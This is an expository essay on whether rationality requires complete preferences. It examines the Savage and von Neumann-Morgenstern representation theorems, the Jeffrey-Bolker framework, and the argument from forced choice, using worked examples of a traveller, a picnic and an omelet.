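# Must a Rational Agent Have Utilities for Every Conceivable Choice, or Can Preferences Wait Until a Decision Arises?

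## Preferences, utilities, credences and what is in dispute

Decision theory studies how agents (usually people, but sometimes committees or governments) choose and how they ought to choose. Its normative side concerns which preferences and beliefs are consistent with one another, whatever the agent wants. Its standard form, expected utility theory, starts from a ranking of options. If the ranking has the right structure, one can derive from it utilities (numbers for how much the agent wants various things) and, in the fuller versions, credences (numbers for how strongly she believes various things). One can then describe her as always favouring the option with the highest utility on average. To have the right structure, the ranking must cover every pair of options in the domain, so that the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Philosophers and economists have doubted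 from the start whether rationality requires such a complete ranking, and in particular whether an agent must have settled in advance how she ranks options she may never meet.

### Decision problems

In the format that the statistician Leonard Savage made standard, a decision problem consists of states, consequences and acts. States are ways the world might be, consequences are what may happen to the agent, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In *Decision Theory*, Bradley (2014) gives the example of a man with an appointment. If he walks, he will be a little late. If he takes the bus, he will be early or very late, depending on the traffic. The numbers in brackets are Bradley's utilities.

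| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Very late, pays for a ticket (−2) | Early, pays for a ticket (1) |
| Walk | A little late, no ticket (−1) | A little late, no ticket (−1) |

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the traveller's credence in heavy traffic is 0.5. The expected utility of the bus is then (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = −0.5, while walking gives −1 whatever the traffic, so he should take the bus. The same holds for any credence in heavy traffic below two thirds. Above that, he should walk.

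All this presupposes that the traveller already has the numbers. Few people could report a utility for being slightly late, and decision theorists do not expect them to. Decision theorists instead start from people's preferences and derive the numbers from them. For example, if someone would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails, she presumably has a higher credence in heads. A representation theorem is a proof that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, all her preferences can be described as maximising expected utility.

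### Preference, indifference and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that preferences are an agent's evaluations of one thing in comparison with another. To prefer X to Y is to take X to be more desirable or choice-worthy than Y. According to the same encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* (2015), some economists define preference by what people choose, or would choose, but most philosophers and decision theorists treat it as a judgment that explains the choice.

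The formal theory takes "at least as preferred as" as its basic relation. If X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X, the agent prefers X. If each is at least as preferred as the other, she is indifferent. If neither is, there is a preference gap.

A gap in an agent's preferences is easy to mistake for indifference, since in both cases she will say that she has no preference. Suppose someone can spend next year in Lisbon or in Kyoto and has no preference between them. Like most people, she prefers Lisbon plus $500 to Lisbon alone. If she were indifferent between the two cities, she would also prefer Lisbon plus $500 to Kyoto. But she has no preference there either, so she has a gap rather than indifference.

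She cannot be indifferent in either comparison, given that her preferences are transitive (if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C). If she were indifferent between Kyoto and Lisbon, she would prefer Lisbon plus $500 to Kyoto, because she prefers it to Lisbon alone. If she were indifferent between Kyoto and Lisbon plus $500, she would prefer Kyoto to Lisbon alone for the same reason. She has neither preference, so both comparisons are gaps.

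Savage knew that indifference and incompleteness are hard to tell apart. As *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts, he chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete on the weak assumption that nobody prefers X to Y and Y to X at once, since at least one of the two is then not preferred to the other. But under this relation, the gap in the traveller's preferences becomes a violation of transitivity, which the standard axioms also require. Lisbon plus $500 is not preferred to Kyoto, and Kyoto is not preferred to Lisbon. Transitivity would then imply that Lisbon plus $500 is not preferred to Lisbon, but the traveller does prefer it.

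### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem delivers

The best-known representation theorem is that of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, from their book of 1944. It leaves credences aside. The options are lotteries, which yield various prizes with known probabilities, and a lottery may have other lotteries among its prizes. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as preferred as the other.
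- Transitivity: if B is at least as preferred as A, and C at least as preferred as B, then C is at least as preferred as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C to which she is indifferent when the alternative is B.
- Independence: if B is at least as preferred as A, this stays true when each becomes one prize in a lottery, with the same chance of getting it and the same prize C otherwise.

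Each of these axioms has critics. Some people object to continuity because they would never accept any chance of death for $10, though the same people will risk crossing a road to pick up a $10 note. Critics of independence cite well-known pairs of gambles, devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, in which many people's choices violate the axiom without seeming foolish.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the prizes such that, of any two lotteries, she weakly prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Her preferences determine this function except for the choice of zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to find it, using an agent who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's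 utility is the probability of Cardiff in the Amsterdam-or-Cardiff lottery that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that probability is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

This result requires completeness. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so if a single utility function matches someone's preferences exactly, she has no gaps in her preferences. No number can be the traveller's utility for Kyoto, because it would have to equal both her utility for Lisbon and her utility for Lisbon plus $500, which are different.

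One can watch the measurement break down. Suppose that at the bottom of the traveller's scale is a year at home, and at the top a year in Lisbon with $50,000. At what chance of the top prize is the lottery exactly as good to her as Kyoto? At 95 per cent she would take the lottery and at 5 per cent she would take Kyoto, but over some stretch in between she has no answer. (So she also violates continuity in the form above, which already takes it for granted that an exact point exists. Anyone who drops completeness has to weaken that axiom as well.)

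### Early doubts

*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) lists von Neumann, Morgenstern and the statistician Francis Anscombe among the authors who soon recognised that it is unrealistic to suppose a person can always compare the alternatives. Sometimes he does not know which he prefers, perhaps only because he lacks information about them. By itself, this casts doubt on the assumption only as a description of people. It need not undermine a normative theory, since real people fall short of every axiom on the list.

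The mathematician Robert Aumann went further in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms because, unlike the others, he found it hard to accept even as a norm, and he developed a version of utility theory without it. His case against the axiom rests on a few kinds of decision in which, he thought, rationality does not require a verdict.

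Some of these decisions concern highly hypothetical situations that the person will never face, and he may feel that he cannot reach an honest answer about them. Others are too complex for him to judge by intuition, and he might prefer to make no decision at all. In other cases, he is willing to make rough comparisons but not exact ones. Aumann imagines someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, but prefers the lottery when the odds are reversed. He is unwilling to say exactly which odds in between would make him indifferent.

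A defender of completeness can reply that the complex decisions are hard only because people have limited time and skill, and that the theory is about ideal reasoners, who would work out the answer. The same reply can be made about some of the hypothetical decisions, but it is less convincing there because it assumes that there is an answer to find. It is weakest in the cocoa case, since a choice between hot drinks is neither remote nor hard to compute, and it is not obvious what further reflection would reveal that put the break-even point at 58 per cent rather than 57. Still, Aumann is appealing to the reader's sense of what rationality requires, and that sense might have to be revised if gaps in an agent's preferences turned out to leave the agent worse off.

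*Constructive Decision Theory* lists Savage himself, Aumann, and the economists Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among those who have argued that rationality does not require complete preferences. It adds that since we recognise indecisiveness in ourselves, it would be strange to exclude it from a theory of tastes. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), preferences are obviously sometimes incomplete on one natural conception of preference. It is much less obvious what should replace the standard theory if they are.

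### Three questions and three views

Aumann's examples run together several questions that one can answer separately.

Many philosophers deny that a rational agent must rank every pair of options, on the ground that rationality constrains the judgments she actually holds but does not oblige her to hold one on every subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a ranking that can be resolved in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. If the traveller would discover on reflection that she had favoured Kyoto all along, her ranking was already complete without her knowing it, but if reflection could lead her either way, she had not yet ranked the options.

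Someone might hold that an agent must rank a pair of options by the time a decision depends on the ranking, but need not rank them any earlier. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not settle whether this is right, because they do not refer to time. They describe the structure of a ranking once it exists.

How reasonable completeness looks depends on which options it covers. It looks reasonable if all the options are investment portfolios, but less so if the agent must also compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. A forum post titled *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* offers a more extreme example, pairing a world where the only food is peach ice cream with a world where Shakespeare never existed. The author has no idea how to compare them, and insists that this is very different from being indifferent between them.

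The size of the domain depends partly on what preferences are for. Someone who is choosing among five objects, A to E, and knows that she prefers A to each of the others can choose without ranking B, C, D and E among themselves. Hansson (1996), in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, developed this observation systematically. He started from two principles, that the logic of preference derives from cases where preferences guide choice, and that agents should avoid excessive effort in comparing options. For a single decision problem, these principles imply conditions much weaker than completeness and transitivity. Both follow if the same preferences must also be able to guide choice from any subset of the original options. In the example, any two of the five objects might be the only ones left, so she must be able to compare every pair, which is what completeness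 requires. But Hansson's argument gives her no reason to compare anything beyond those five objects.

On the complete-in-advance view, a rational agent already prefers one option or is indifferent between the two, for every conceivable pair of options. The traveller's attitude to Kyoto is then either a defect or a sign that she does not know her own preferences.

On the extendability view, gaps in an agent's preferences are rational as long as at least one completion exists. A completion is a ranking without gaps that agrees with every preference the agent already has and obeys the other axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most decision theorists favour something like this view, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. With only the three options in play, the traveller meets the condition. Kyoto could go above Lisbon plus $500, level with it, between the two Lisbon options,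 level with plain Lisbon, or below plain Lisbon, and each of these five rankings respects her one preference. Someone who preferred Lisbon to Kyoto, Kyoto to Oslo, Oslo to Rome and Rome to Lisbon would fail, even if she had no view on Lisbon against Oslo or Kyoto against Rome, because no transitive ranking can contain that cycle. The agent doesn't have to adopt a completion or know of one, but her preferences must fit into some ranking of everything in the large domain, including options she will never consider.

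On the as-needed view, an agent may form preferences when a decision arises and need not have them before. The traveller can leave Kyoto and Lisbon unranked until someone offers her the choice. This is compatible with the extendability view, since someone could hold that preferences can wait but that whatever preferences an agent has at any moment must have a completion. Someone who accepts the as-needed view but rejects this further requirement needs another account of what keeps an agent's later preferences consistent with her earlier ones.

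The as-needed view fits best where a gap in someone's preferences could be filled in several ways, so that deciding is partly a matter of creating a preference. It is less useful where the gap cannot be filled. A person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, and she might not form a preference in time if she ever had to choose between them.

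## How many choices the standard theorems require an agent to rank

The more options count as conceivable, the more the complete-in-advance view demands of an agent. In Savage's theory, every function from the listed states to the listed consequences counts as an act (Drechsler 2012, *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*). The agent must rank all of these acts, including the many that nobody could perform.

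### Every function is an act

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend Saturday afternoon at a picnic, at the museum or at home. It may be rainy, cloudy or sunny. She cares about four possible consequences: a dry picnic, a soaking, an afternoon at the museum and an afternoon at home. If she goes for a picnic, she gets a soaking if it rains and a dry picnic otherwise. The weather makes no difference to the other two options. She has three pairs of options to compare.

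Savage's rule requires her to rank far more acts. An act can assign any of the four consequences to each of rain, cloud and sun, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 acts and (64 × 63)/2 = 2,016 pairs. She cannot perform 61 of these acts, including one that gives her a soaking if it is sunny and a dry picnic if it rains.

Four of the 64 are constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Staying at home is one, and so is having a dry picnic even when it rains. Savage's preference relation holds only between acts, so he needs constant acts to compare consequences. To rank the museum above an afternoon at home, he compares the act that leads to the museum in every state with the act that leads to home in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, point out that Savage never states the assumption that every consequence has its constant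 act, although his derivation of utilities depends on it.

They show what is wrong with it using Savage's own omelet example. John finds five good eggs already broken into a bowl and a sixth egg, possibly rotten, on the table.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
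| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

This example has six consequences and two states, so Savage's rule gives 36 acts. One of them is the constant act of getting a six-egg omelet in both states, which John would have to make from five good eggs and a rotten one if the sixth egg were bad. In another of Savage's examples, someone has bought a tennis racket instead of a bathing suit. The constant act gives her a refreshing swim even in the state where she is stuck on the beach with the racket.

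Gaifman and Liu have no objection to ordinary hypothetical choices, which decision theorists discuss all the time. They grant that John can imagine a miraculous omelet. But the theory also requires him to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside real possibilities and give it a utility on the same scale. It is hard to see why failing to do this would be irrational.

### Does she need to store 2,016 comparisons?

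A defender of completeness can reply that an agent may have a preference between two acts she has never thought about, because she has a disposition that settles how she would judge them, so she doesn't need to store a list of comparisons. Similarly, someone who can add has an answer to sums she has never seen, in the sense that she would give it if asked.

The picnic example supports this reply to some extent. Give the best consequence, the dry picnic, utility 1 and the worst, the soaking, utility 0. That leaves two utilities to settle, say 0.6 for the museum and 0.4 for home. It also leaves two credences, say 0.3 in rain and 0.2 in cloud, since the credence in sun must then be 0.5. These four numbers fix the expected utility of all 64 acts, and so they fix all 2,016 comparisons. The picnic has expected utility 0.7, the museum 0.6 and home 0.4. She also has a preference between these two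 peculiar acts:

- P: a dry picnic if it is sunny, and a soaking otherwise.
- Q: the museum if it is rainy or sunny, and a soaking if it is cloudy.

P has expected utility 0.5 and Q has 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so she prefers P. An agent with four exact numbers can calculate her preferences this way and doesn't need a long list of them, so the number of comparisons is not a good objection to completeness.

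But she may not have four exact numbers. Suppose she values the museum somewhere between 0.55 and 0.65, and nothing about her determines a more exact value. This doesn't affect her actual decision, because the picnic is better than the museum at any value in this range. But the value of Q can now be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.52, so she has no settled preference between P and Q. Her disposition is enough to settle what she does on Saturday, but it doesn't rank every pair of acts in Savage's domain. The analogy with addition fails here because the rules of addition determine every sum, whereas her attitudes to museums may not determine every comparison.

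Savage's theorem cannot supply the missing precision, since it derives probabilities and utilities from a ranking that is already complete. Gaifman and Liu observe that people instead form preferences from how likely they think outcomes are and how much they care about them. John forms his preference by thinking about how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much he minds washing a saucer, not by questioning himself about his preference relation. This fits the idea that a few attitudes generate many preferences, but it gives no reason to think that those attitudes are exact.

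Savage's theorem needs more than 64 acts. As Gaifman and Liu note, a ranking over finitely many events usually puts some limits on an agent's credences and utilities without determining them. With finitely many comparisons, the museum's utility can shift slightly without changing the order of any two acts. Narrowing the range requires more events, such as coin tosses. A single toss splits each kind of weather into two states, which makes six states, 4,096 acts and more than eight million pairs of acts. With ten tosses, the number of acts has 1,850 digits.

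Savage's axioms require an agent to rank infinitely many choices. One of them implies that, if one event is more probable than another, the agent can divide the states into finitely many parts so small that adding any one of them to the less probable event would still leave it less probable. If a single state had some probability, it would be more probable than an event with none, so the agent could divide the states into parts that were each less probable than that state. But one of those parts would contain the state, so it could not be less probable. No single state can therefore have any probability, which means there must be infinitely many states. Savage's proof requires at least as many states as there are real numbers, because he also assumes that, for any infinite list of events, the domain contains the event that at least one of them happens. He found it peculiar to insist on this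 assumption but saw no way of avoiding it.

### Looking before leaping

Savage did not think people could apply his theory to their whole lives. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son quotes a passage where Savage sums up his own approach as "Look before you leap" and the opposing approach as "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." These proverbs correspond closely to the complete-in-advance and as-needed views. Savage then admitted that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" in the way the first proverb recommends.

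One reason it is so hard is that Savage treats every later decision as part of the present one. If John breaks the egg into the bowl and it turns out to be rotten, he must decide what to do about breakfast. As Drechsler recounts, Savage's answer is that John described his options too coarsely. He should replace "break it into the bowl" with several acts, such as breaking it into the bowl and, if it is rotten, having toast, or breaking it into the bowl and, if it is rotten, taking the family to a restaurant. With ten later choices between two options, each of his present options would become 1,024 plans, even if he ignored plans in which the later choices depend on what he learns.

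Savage's solution was to confine the theory to small worlds, simplified decision problems that leave out most distinctions. *Making decisions in large worlds*, by the economist Ken Binmore, defines a small world as one in which an agent can always think through its choices in advance, and a large world as one in which some choices can't be settled until they arise.

This reduces the number of states and consequences but does not remove the impossible acts. John's kitchen is a very small world, and he still cannot perform 33 of its 36 acts.

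The simplified problem may also give the wrong answer. Drechsler describes the statistician Glenn Shafer's refinement of the omelet problem, in which a guest can tell whether eggs are less than 36 hours old. Each of John's two states then divides into a fresh and a stale version, and a six-egg omelet turns out to be a gamble between an excellent omelet and an ordinary one. Savage considered a simplification good if it yields the same credences and utilities as an infinitely detailed description, which he called the grand world. He showed that the utilities always match if his axioms hold, but the credences may differ.

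Suppose someone may win an umbrella, which is worth 10 to her if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, and her credence in rain is 0.3. A bet that wins her the umbrella if it rains is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her, and one that wins it if it stays dry is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If her small world contains only two states, rain and dry weather, and two prizes, an umbrella and nothing, then her preferences are exactly those of someone who likes umbrellas equally in all weathers and whose credence in rain is 3/3.7, or about 0.81. She would discover that 0.81 is not her credence only by considering a larger problem, such as one that includes bets for money, where she would rather bet on dry weather.

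She cannot tell from inside the small world that anything is wrong, since her preferences there are perfectly consistent. And there is no point at which further detail would guarantee the right answer. According to Drechsler, Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction" and pointed out that nobody can verify whether her small-world credences agree with it. (In *Savage Revisited* (1986), Shafer argues more generally that Savage's case for his axioms depends on assumptions that experiments have refuted.)

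Adding detail also makes the ranking much longer. In the omelet problem, distinguishing fresh eggs from stale ones raises the number of states from two to four and the number of consequences from six to eleven. Savage's rule then gives 14,641 acts instead of 36. A more detailed analysis therefore makes it less plausible that the agent already has all the required preferences.

Binmore's (2017) reading of Savage's restriction, in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, changes what completeness means. His imagined agent, Alice, starts with gut feelings rather than consistent credences. For each course that events might take, she asks what her gut feelings would be after experiencing it. The answers are likely to be inconsistent, so she adjusts them until they fit together, giving more weight to those she is more confident in. Her attitudes satisfy Savage's axioms only at the end of this process,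 which Binmore calls "massaging". She can then summarise them all in a single set of initial credences, and the usual rule for updating credences on evidence becomes a bookkeeping device that saves her from having to remember all her conclusions.

Binmore's evidence includes the story that Savage gave inconsistent answers to Allais's pairs of gambles and changed them when someone pointed this out. On this reading, producing a complete and consistent ranking takes a lot of work. Someone who has not done that work because the problem is too large has not, by leaving it undone, violated a norm that applied to her at the start.

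Binmore thinks Alice cannot finish this work in a large world, because she would have to anticipate every piece of information she might receive, including discoveries that would change her idea of what is possible. Nobody would criticise Newton for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add up. When something happens whose implications Alice had not explored, she would be foolish not to think again, even if she then changes her mind in a way her earlier credences did not provide for.

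Binmore's point is partly about what the ideal of rationality is, so a defender of the complete-in-advance view could not fully answer it by saying that real people fall short of that ideal. Savage's axioms require an agent's judgments to be consistent with one another, but not to be accurate. Physicists still use both quantum theory and relativity, although the two conflict where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. Binmore takes this as a sign that rationality sometimes involves weighing consistency against accuracy. He offers no formal model of how the massaging should go, and he makes clear that the account is his own reconstruction of Savage.

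### A smaller domain

Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's framework but remove most of the constant acts. They assume only that there are two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other. These could be ordinary. In one, John might receive $20 whatever the state of the egg, and in the other, things might stay as they are whatever its state. We can assign the $20 utility 1 and the status quo utility 0.

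They can then measure the utility of a six-egg omelet without asking John to imagine making one with a rotten egg. Suppose his credence that the egg is good is 0.8, and he is offered two acts. The first gives him a six-egg omelet if the egg is good. The second gives him $20 if the egg is good and a spinner also lands in a marked area. Otherwise, both acts leave things as they are. The marked area is enlarged until he is indifferent between the two acts. If his overall chance of winning the $20 is then 0.2, the omelet's utility is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. He has only had to consider the omelet in the state where he could get it.

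This removes the most extravagant acts. Gaifman and Liu still assume, with Savage, that the agent can cut and paste acts, taking what one act yields in some states and what another yields in the rest. In John's case, each egg state has three possible consequences, so cutting and pasting his three options gives nine acts instead of 36. One of the nine yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a five-egg omelet with no washing-up if it is rotten. Each outcome is possible in its state, but John can't perform this act unless he knows beforehand whether the egg is rotten. Adding the two constant acts and their combinations raises the total to 25.

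Their result covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences. They argue that this is enough for a theory of choice, because people face finitely many options with finitely many consequences. They also show that Savage could have used an infinite list of events numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, instead of as many events as there are real numbers.

However, the list must still be infinite, and the ranking must still cover every pair of acts. If John cannot say whether he would rather have the omelet or the $20 for some range of spinner settings, the measurement fails as it did for the traveller's utility for Kyoto. What an agent has to imagine is more realistic in Gaifman and Liu's system than in Savage's, but an agent with a preference gap still fails both standards of rationality.

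### Preferences over propositions

A more radical way to avoid impossible acts is to give up the division into states, consequences and acts. Richard Jeffrey proposed that preferences, credences and utilities should all apply to propositions, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out the axioms. "It rains", "I go for a swim with my friends" and "I get cramp" are all propositions. Preferring one proposition to another roughly means preferring that the first be true rather than the second.

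Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains how utilities combine in this framework. The main axiom is averaging. If A and B cannot both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then she ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B". In the resulting theory, the utility of "A or B" is the average of the two utilities, weighted by her credences:

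U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose someone has credence 0.18 that she will swim without getting cramp and credence 0.02 that she will swim and get cramp. The first outcome has utility 10 for her, and the second has utility −40. The utility of swimming is then (0.18 × 10 + 0.02 × −40)/0.2 = 5. This lies between −40 and 10, closer to 10 because she thinks cramp is unlikely.

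Propositions combined in this way keep the agent's actual credences. Savage's framework instead allows any consequence to depend on any event. As Broome notes, an agent might have to rank a gamble in which tomorrow's weather is fine if a coin lands heads, although she knows that coins do not control the weather. She never has to consider such a gamble in the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. The nearest proposition there is the ordinary one "the coin lands heads and the weather is fine", which has whatever credence she gives it.

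Similarly, John gives credence zero to "the sixth egg is rotten and I make a good six-egg omelet with it", so he can, and in fact must, leave it out. Averaging places "A or B" strictly between A and B whenever the agent prefers one to the other, but if B had credence zero, the formula would give "A or B" the same utility as A.

The Jeffrey-Bolker theorem requires an agent to rank fewer things than Savage's does, but Broome reports that the resulting ranking usually determines the agent's credences less tightly. Two people with different credences may therefore rank every proposition in the same order. The exception is an agent whose utilities have no upper or lower limit.

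A second problem arises if one uses the ranking directly to make choices. Broome discusses a player who faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, who thinks much as she does. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one acts nastily, she gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the player's credence that her twin will act as she does is 0.9. Then the proposition that she acts nicely has utility 4.5, and the proposition that she acts nastily has 1.6. Yet her choice has no effect on her twin's, and whatever her twin does, she gets more by acting nastily. Broome concludes that the framework correctly describes which propositions it would be better to have true, even if it is wrong about what to do. One can also keep the framework and add a different rule for choosing. Either way, a complete ranking of propositions does not by itself settle every decision.

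Subjective naturalism starts from the idea that an agent is part of the physical world. A theory of her attitudes should therefore be rich enough to include any proposition she can consider, including propositions about herself, and austere enough not to require her to rank things she is certain cannot happen. Savage's framework is not rich enough because acts are not events in it, so the agent has no credence in "I will break the egg into the bowl". It is not austere enough because it counts every function from states to outcomes as an act, so she must rank even acts she is certain are impossible. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework satisfies both requirements, so its advantage is more general than its treatment of impossible acts.

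This is a good reason to prefer Jeffrey and Bolker's choice of domain to Savage's, but it does not support completeness within that domain. Bolker's axioms still require a complete ranking of all the propositions except the contradictory one. The framework includes every proposition one can build from others with "not" and "or", so the number grows quickly. Three independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether it rains, whether she swims and whether she gets cramp, generate 255 propositions that are not contradictory and 32,385 pairs, sixteen times as many pairs as in the picnic example. Five questions generate more than four billion propositions.

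Bolker also assumes that one can always divide a proposition further. Swimming divides into swimming with and without cramp, and swimming with cramp divides into drowning and surviving. The domain is therefore infinite, and it even contains disjunctions of infinitely many propositions. Nobody considers all of these propositions. An agent may understand each part of "either it rains and I stay at home, or it is dry and I get cramp while swimming" without ever having considered how much she would welcome the whole disjunction. If the case for austerity is that a theory should not go beyond the agent's own view of the world, it is not clear why the theory should attribute preferences to her that she has never formed.

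### Valuing events without valuing worlds

Working with propositions might at least reduce how much an agent must evaluate before she acts. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues for something like this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He criticises the picture on which an agent has a utility function over possible worlds, each a complete physical description of the universe, and works out the value of everything else from that function. He adds to this picture the requirement that the function be computable, so that a program could calculate the utility of any world as precisely as one likes.

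In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, utilities apply directly to events, which are propositions. The framework does not require complete worlds, since Bolker's axioms allow every event to be described in more detail. An agent can care about tables, chairs or people without first translating these into facts about particles. She can also revise her expectations as she goes along without assessing the whole history of the universe.

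Demski illustrates this with an agent who gets 10 for pressing a button on any day she likes and −10 if she never presses it. No program can compute this utility from a complete history by checking one day after another. If she never presses the button, the program will go on looking for ever. But she can still have an expectation at each point. Suppose that she starts with credence 0.2 that she will never press the button and divides the remaining 0.8 among the days, with 0.4 on the first, 0.2 on the second, 0.1 on the third and so on. Her expected utility is 6 at the start, about 3.3 after one day without pressing and 0 after two. She never has to inspect an infinite history. (An agent who reasoned like this would of course press the button at once.)

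This somewhat helps the as-needed view, because it separates having a value for the event in question from having a value for every complete world. But Demski still requires the agent's values for events to fit together according to the averaging formula, and he acknowledges that maintaining this can be very difficult. The version he favours is based on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can gradually improve its credences about mathematical and other claims. In this version, the agent may update her expectations however she likes, provided that nobody can too easily exploit them through bets. Demski later said that he had combined three points for illustration: that beliefs can apply directly to events, that utilities can too, and that utility functions which no program can compute then seem less strange.

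In a review of Demski's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematical theory of agents, agreed that specifying what an agent's preferences are about is a serious problem when the agent's understanding of physics may change. But she thought the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offered at best a hint of a solution. One would still have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that such an agent behaves sensibly. She also thought it unnecessary to give up utility functions, because infra-Bayesian physicalism, which replaces ordinary expected values with a more cautious kind, addresses the problem while keeping them. She admitted that this theory has its own difficulties.

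Kosoy was also unconvinced that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute, and she gave an example to show that valuing events directly may not help with them. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random at the beginning of time, and the agent's button goes down on day n if and only if the program stops after exactly n steps. This process is easy to simulate for any number of days. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no algorithm can compute. The agent's expected utility depends on that probability, so the agent cannot compute it either.

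Demski's example works because he chose a simple distribution over days. So even if an agent does not have to value whole worlds, she may be unable to work out the value of the single event she is asked about.

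## Whether having to choose shows that one already had a preference

An agent who cannot work out how much an option is worth to her may still have to take it or leave it. Some people think this shows that she had a preference all along. Suppose someone puts two tickets in front of the traveller, one for a year in Lisbon and one for a year in Kyoto, and tells her to keep one. She may protest that she has no preference, but she will keep one of them. The argument from forced choice generalises from this:

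1. If an agent has to choose between two options, she will pick one.
2. If she picks one, she ranks it at least as high as the other.
3. So, of any two options, she ranks one at least as high as the other.

If this argument worked, completeness would hardly be a demanding norm. Every agent would satisfy it just by being able to act.

### What a pick reveals

People do not always pick one of the things on offer. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, could not decide between them and bought neither. If the shop had stocked only one, he would have bought it. A single ranking of all three options cannot explain this, even if buying neither counts as an option he picked. Since he would have bought either encyclopedia on its own, the ranking would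 have to place both above buying nothing, and he would then have bought one of them.

We can set such cases aside by supposing that the agent must take one of the two options. Even then, there may be no fact about which she would pick. The traveller may be like a coin lying in a drawer, which would land heads or tails if someone tossed it, though nothing about the coin settles which. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who observed that people facing the same choice repeatedly often switch between the options, even when their tastes have not changed in any systematic way.

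The argument also does not show that the preference existed before the choice. Someone who keeps the Lisbon ticket may have come to prefer Lisbon while she was looking at the tickets. The second premise is about her ranking at the moment she picks, so an advocate of the as-needed view can accept both premises and still deny that she had the preference the day before. And the argument does not apply to pairs that never come up for choice, such as the impossible acts in John's kitchen.

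The second premise is doubtful. A shopper facing a shelf of identical tins takes one, and nobody concludes that she prefers it to the others. She can take it as long as she doesn't prefer any of the others. The usual explanation is that she is indifferent, but someone with a preference gap can meet that condition too.

The economist Eric Danan (2005) writes in *Dissertation Abstract* that if we assume someone's preferences are complete, her choices reveal them straightforwardly, since she weakly prefers X to Y if and only if she selects X when Y is the alternative. Anyone who uses this link between choice and preference to argue that preferences are complete is therefore assuming the conclusion.

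The second premise is true by definition if ranking X at least as high as Y just means being disposed to pick X. Some economists use "preference" this way, but von Neumann and Morgenstern seem to have meant something else. As Cailloux and Destercke recall, von Neumann and Morgenstern based the measurement of utility on an "immediate sensation of preference" and described the agent with complete preferences as having "a clear intuition of preference" between any two events. Making the traveller take a ticket does not give her such an intuition.

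The definition also has drawbacks. We could no longer explain the traveller's choice of Lisbon by saying that she preferred it, because that would only repeat that she was disposed to pick it. And people's preferences would be complete but often intransitive. The decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa noted in 1957 that people often choose intransitively when they force themselves to choose between options they cannot compare.

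Savage's relation, "is not preferred to", better fits what we can infer from a pick. If the traveller takes the Lisbon ticket, and she never takes one option while preferring the other, we can conclude that she does not prefer Kyoto, but not that she ranks Lisbon at least as high. If we weaken the second premise to match, the argument shows only that Savage's relation is complete, which is true of the traveller even though she has a gap in her preferences.

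### Telling a gap from a tie

The traveller still didn't prefer Lisbon when it came with an extra $500. This is an example of the small-improvement test, in which someone has no preference between two options and one of them is improved by an amount she definitely cares about. If she still doesn't prefer the improved option to the other, she has a gap.

One can also use improvements to measure a gap. Suppose the traveller starts to prefer Lisbon to Kyoto when Lisbon comes with $8,000, and starts to prefer Kyoto when Lisbon costs her an extra $6,000. Her gap is then $14,000 wide. If she were indifferent between the cities, the width would be zero.

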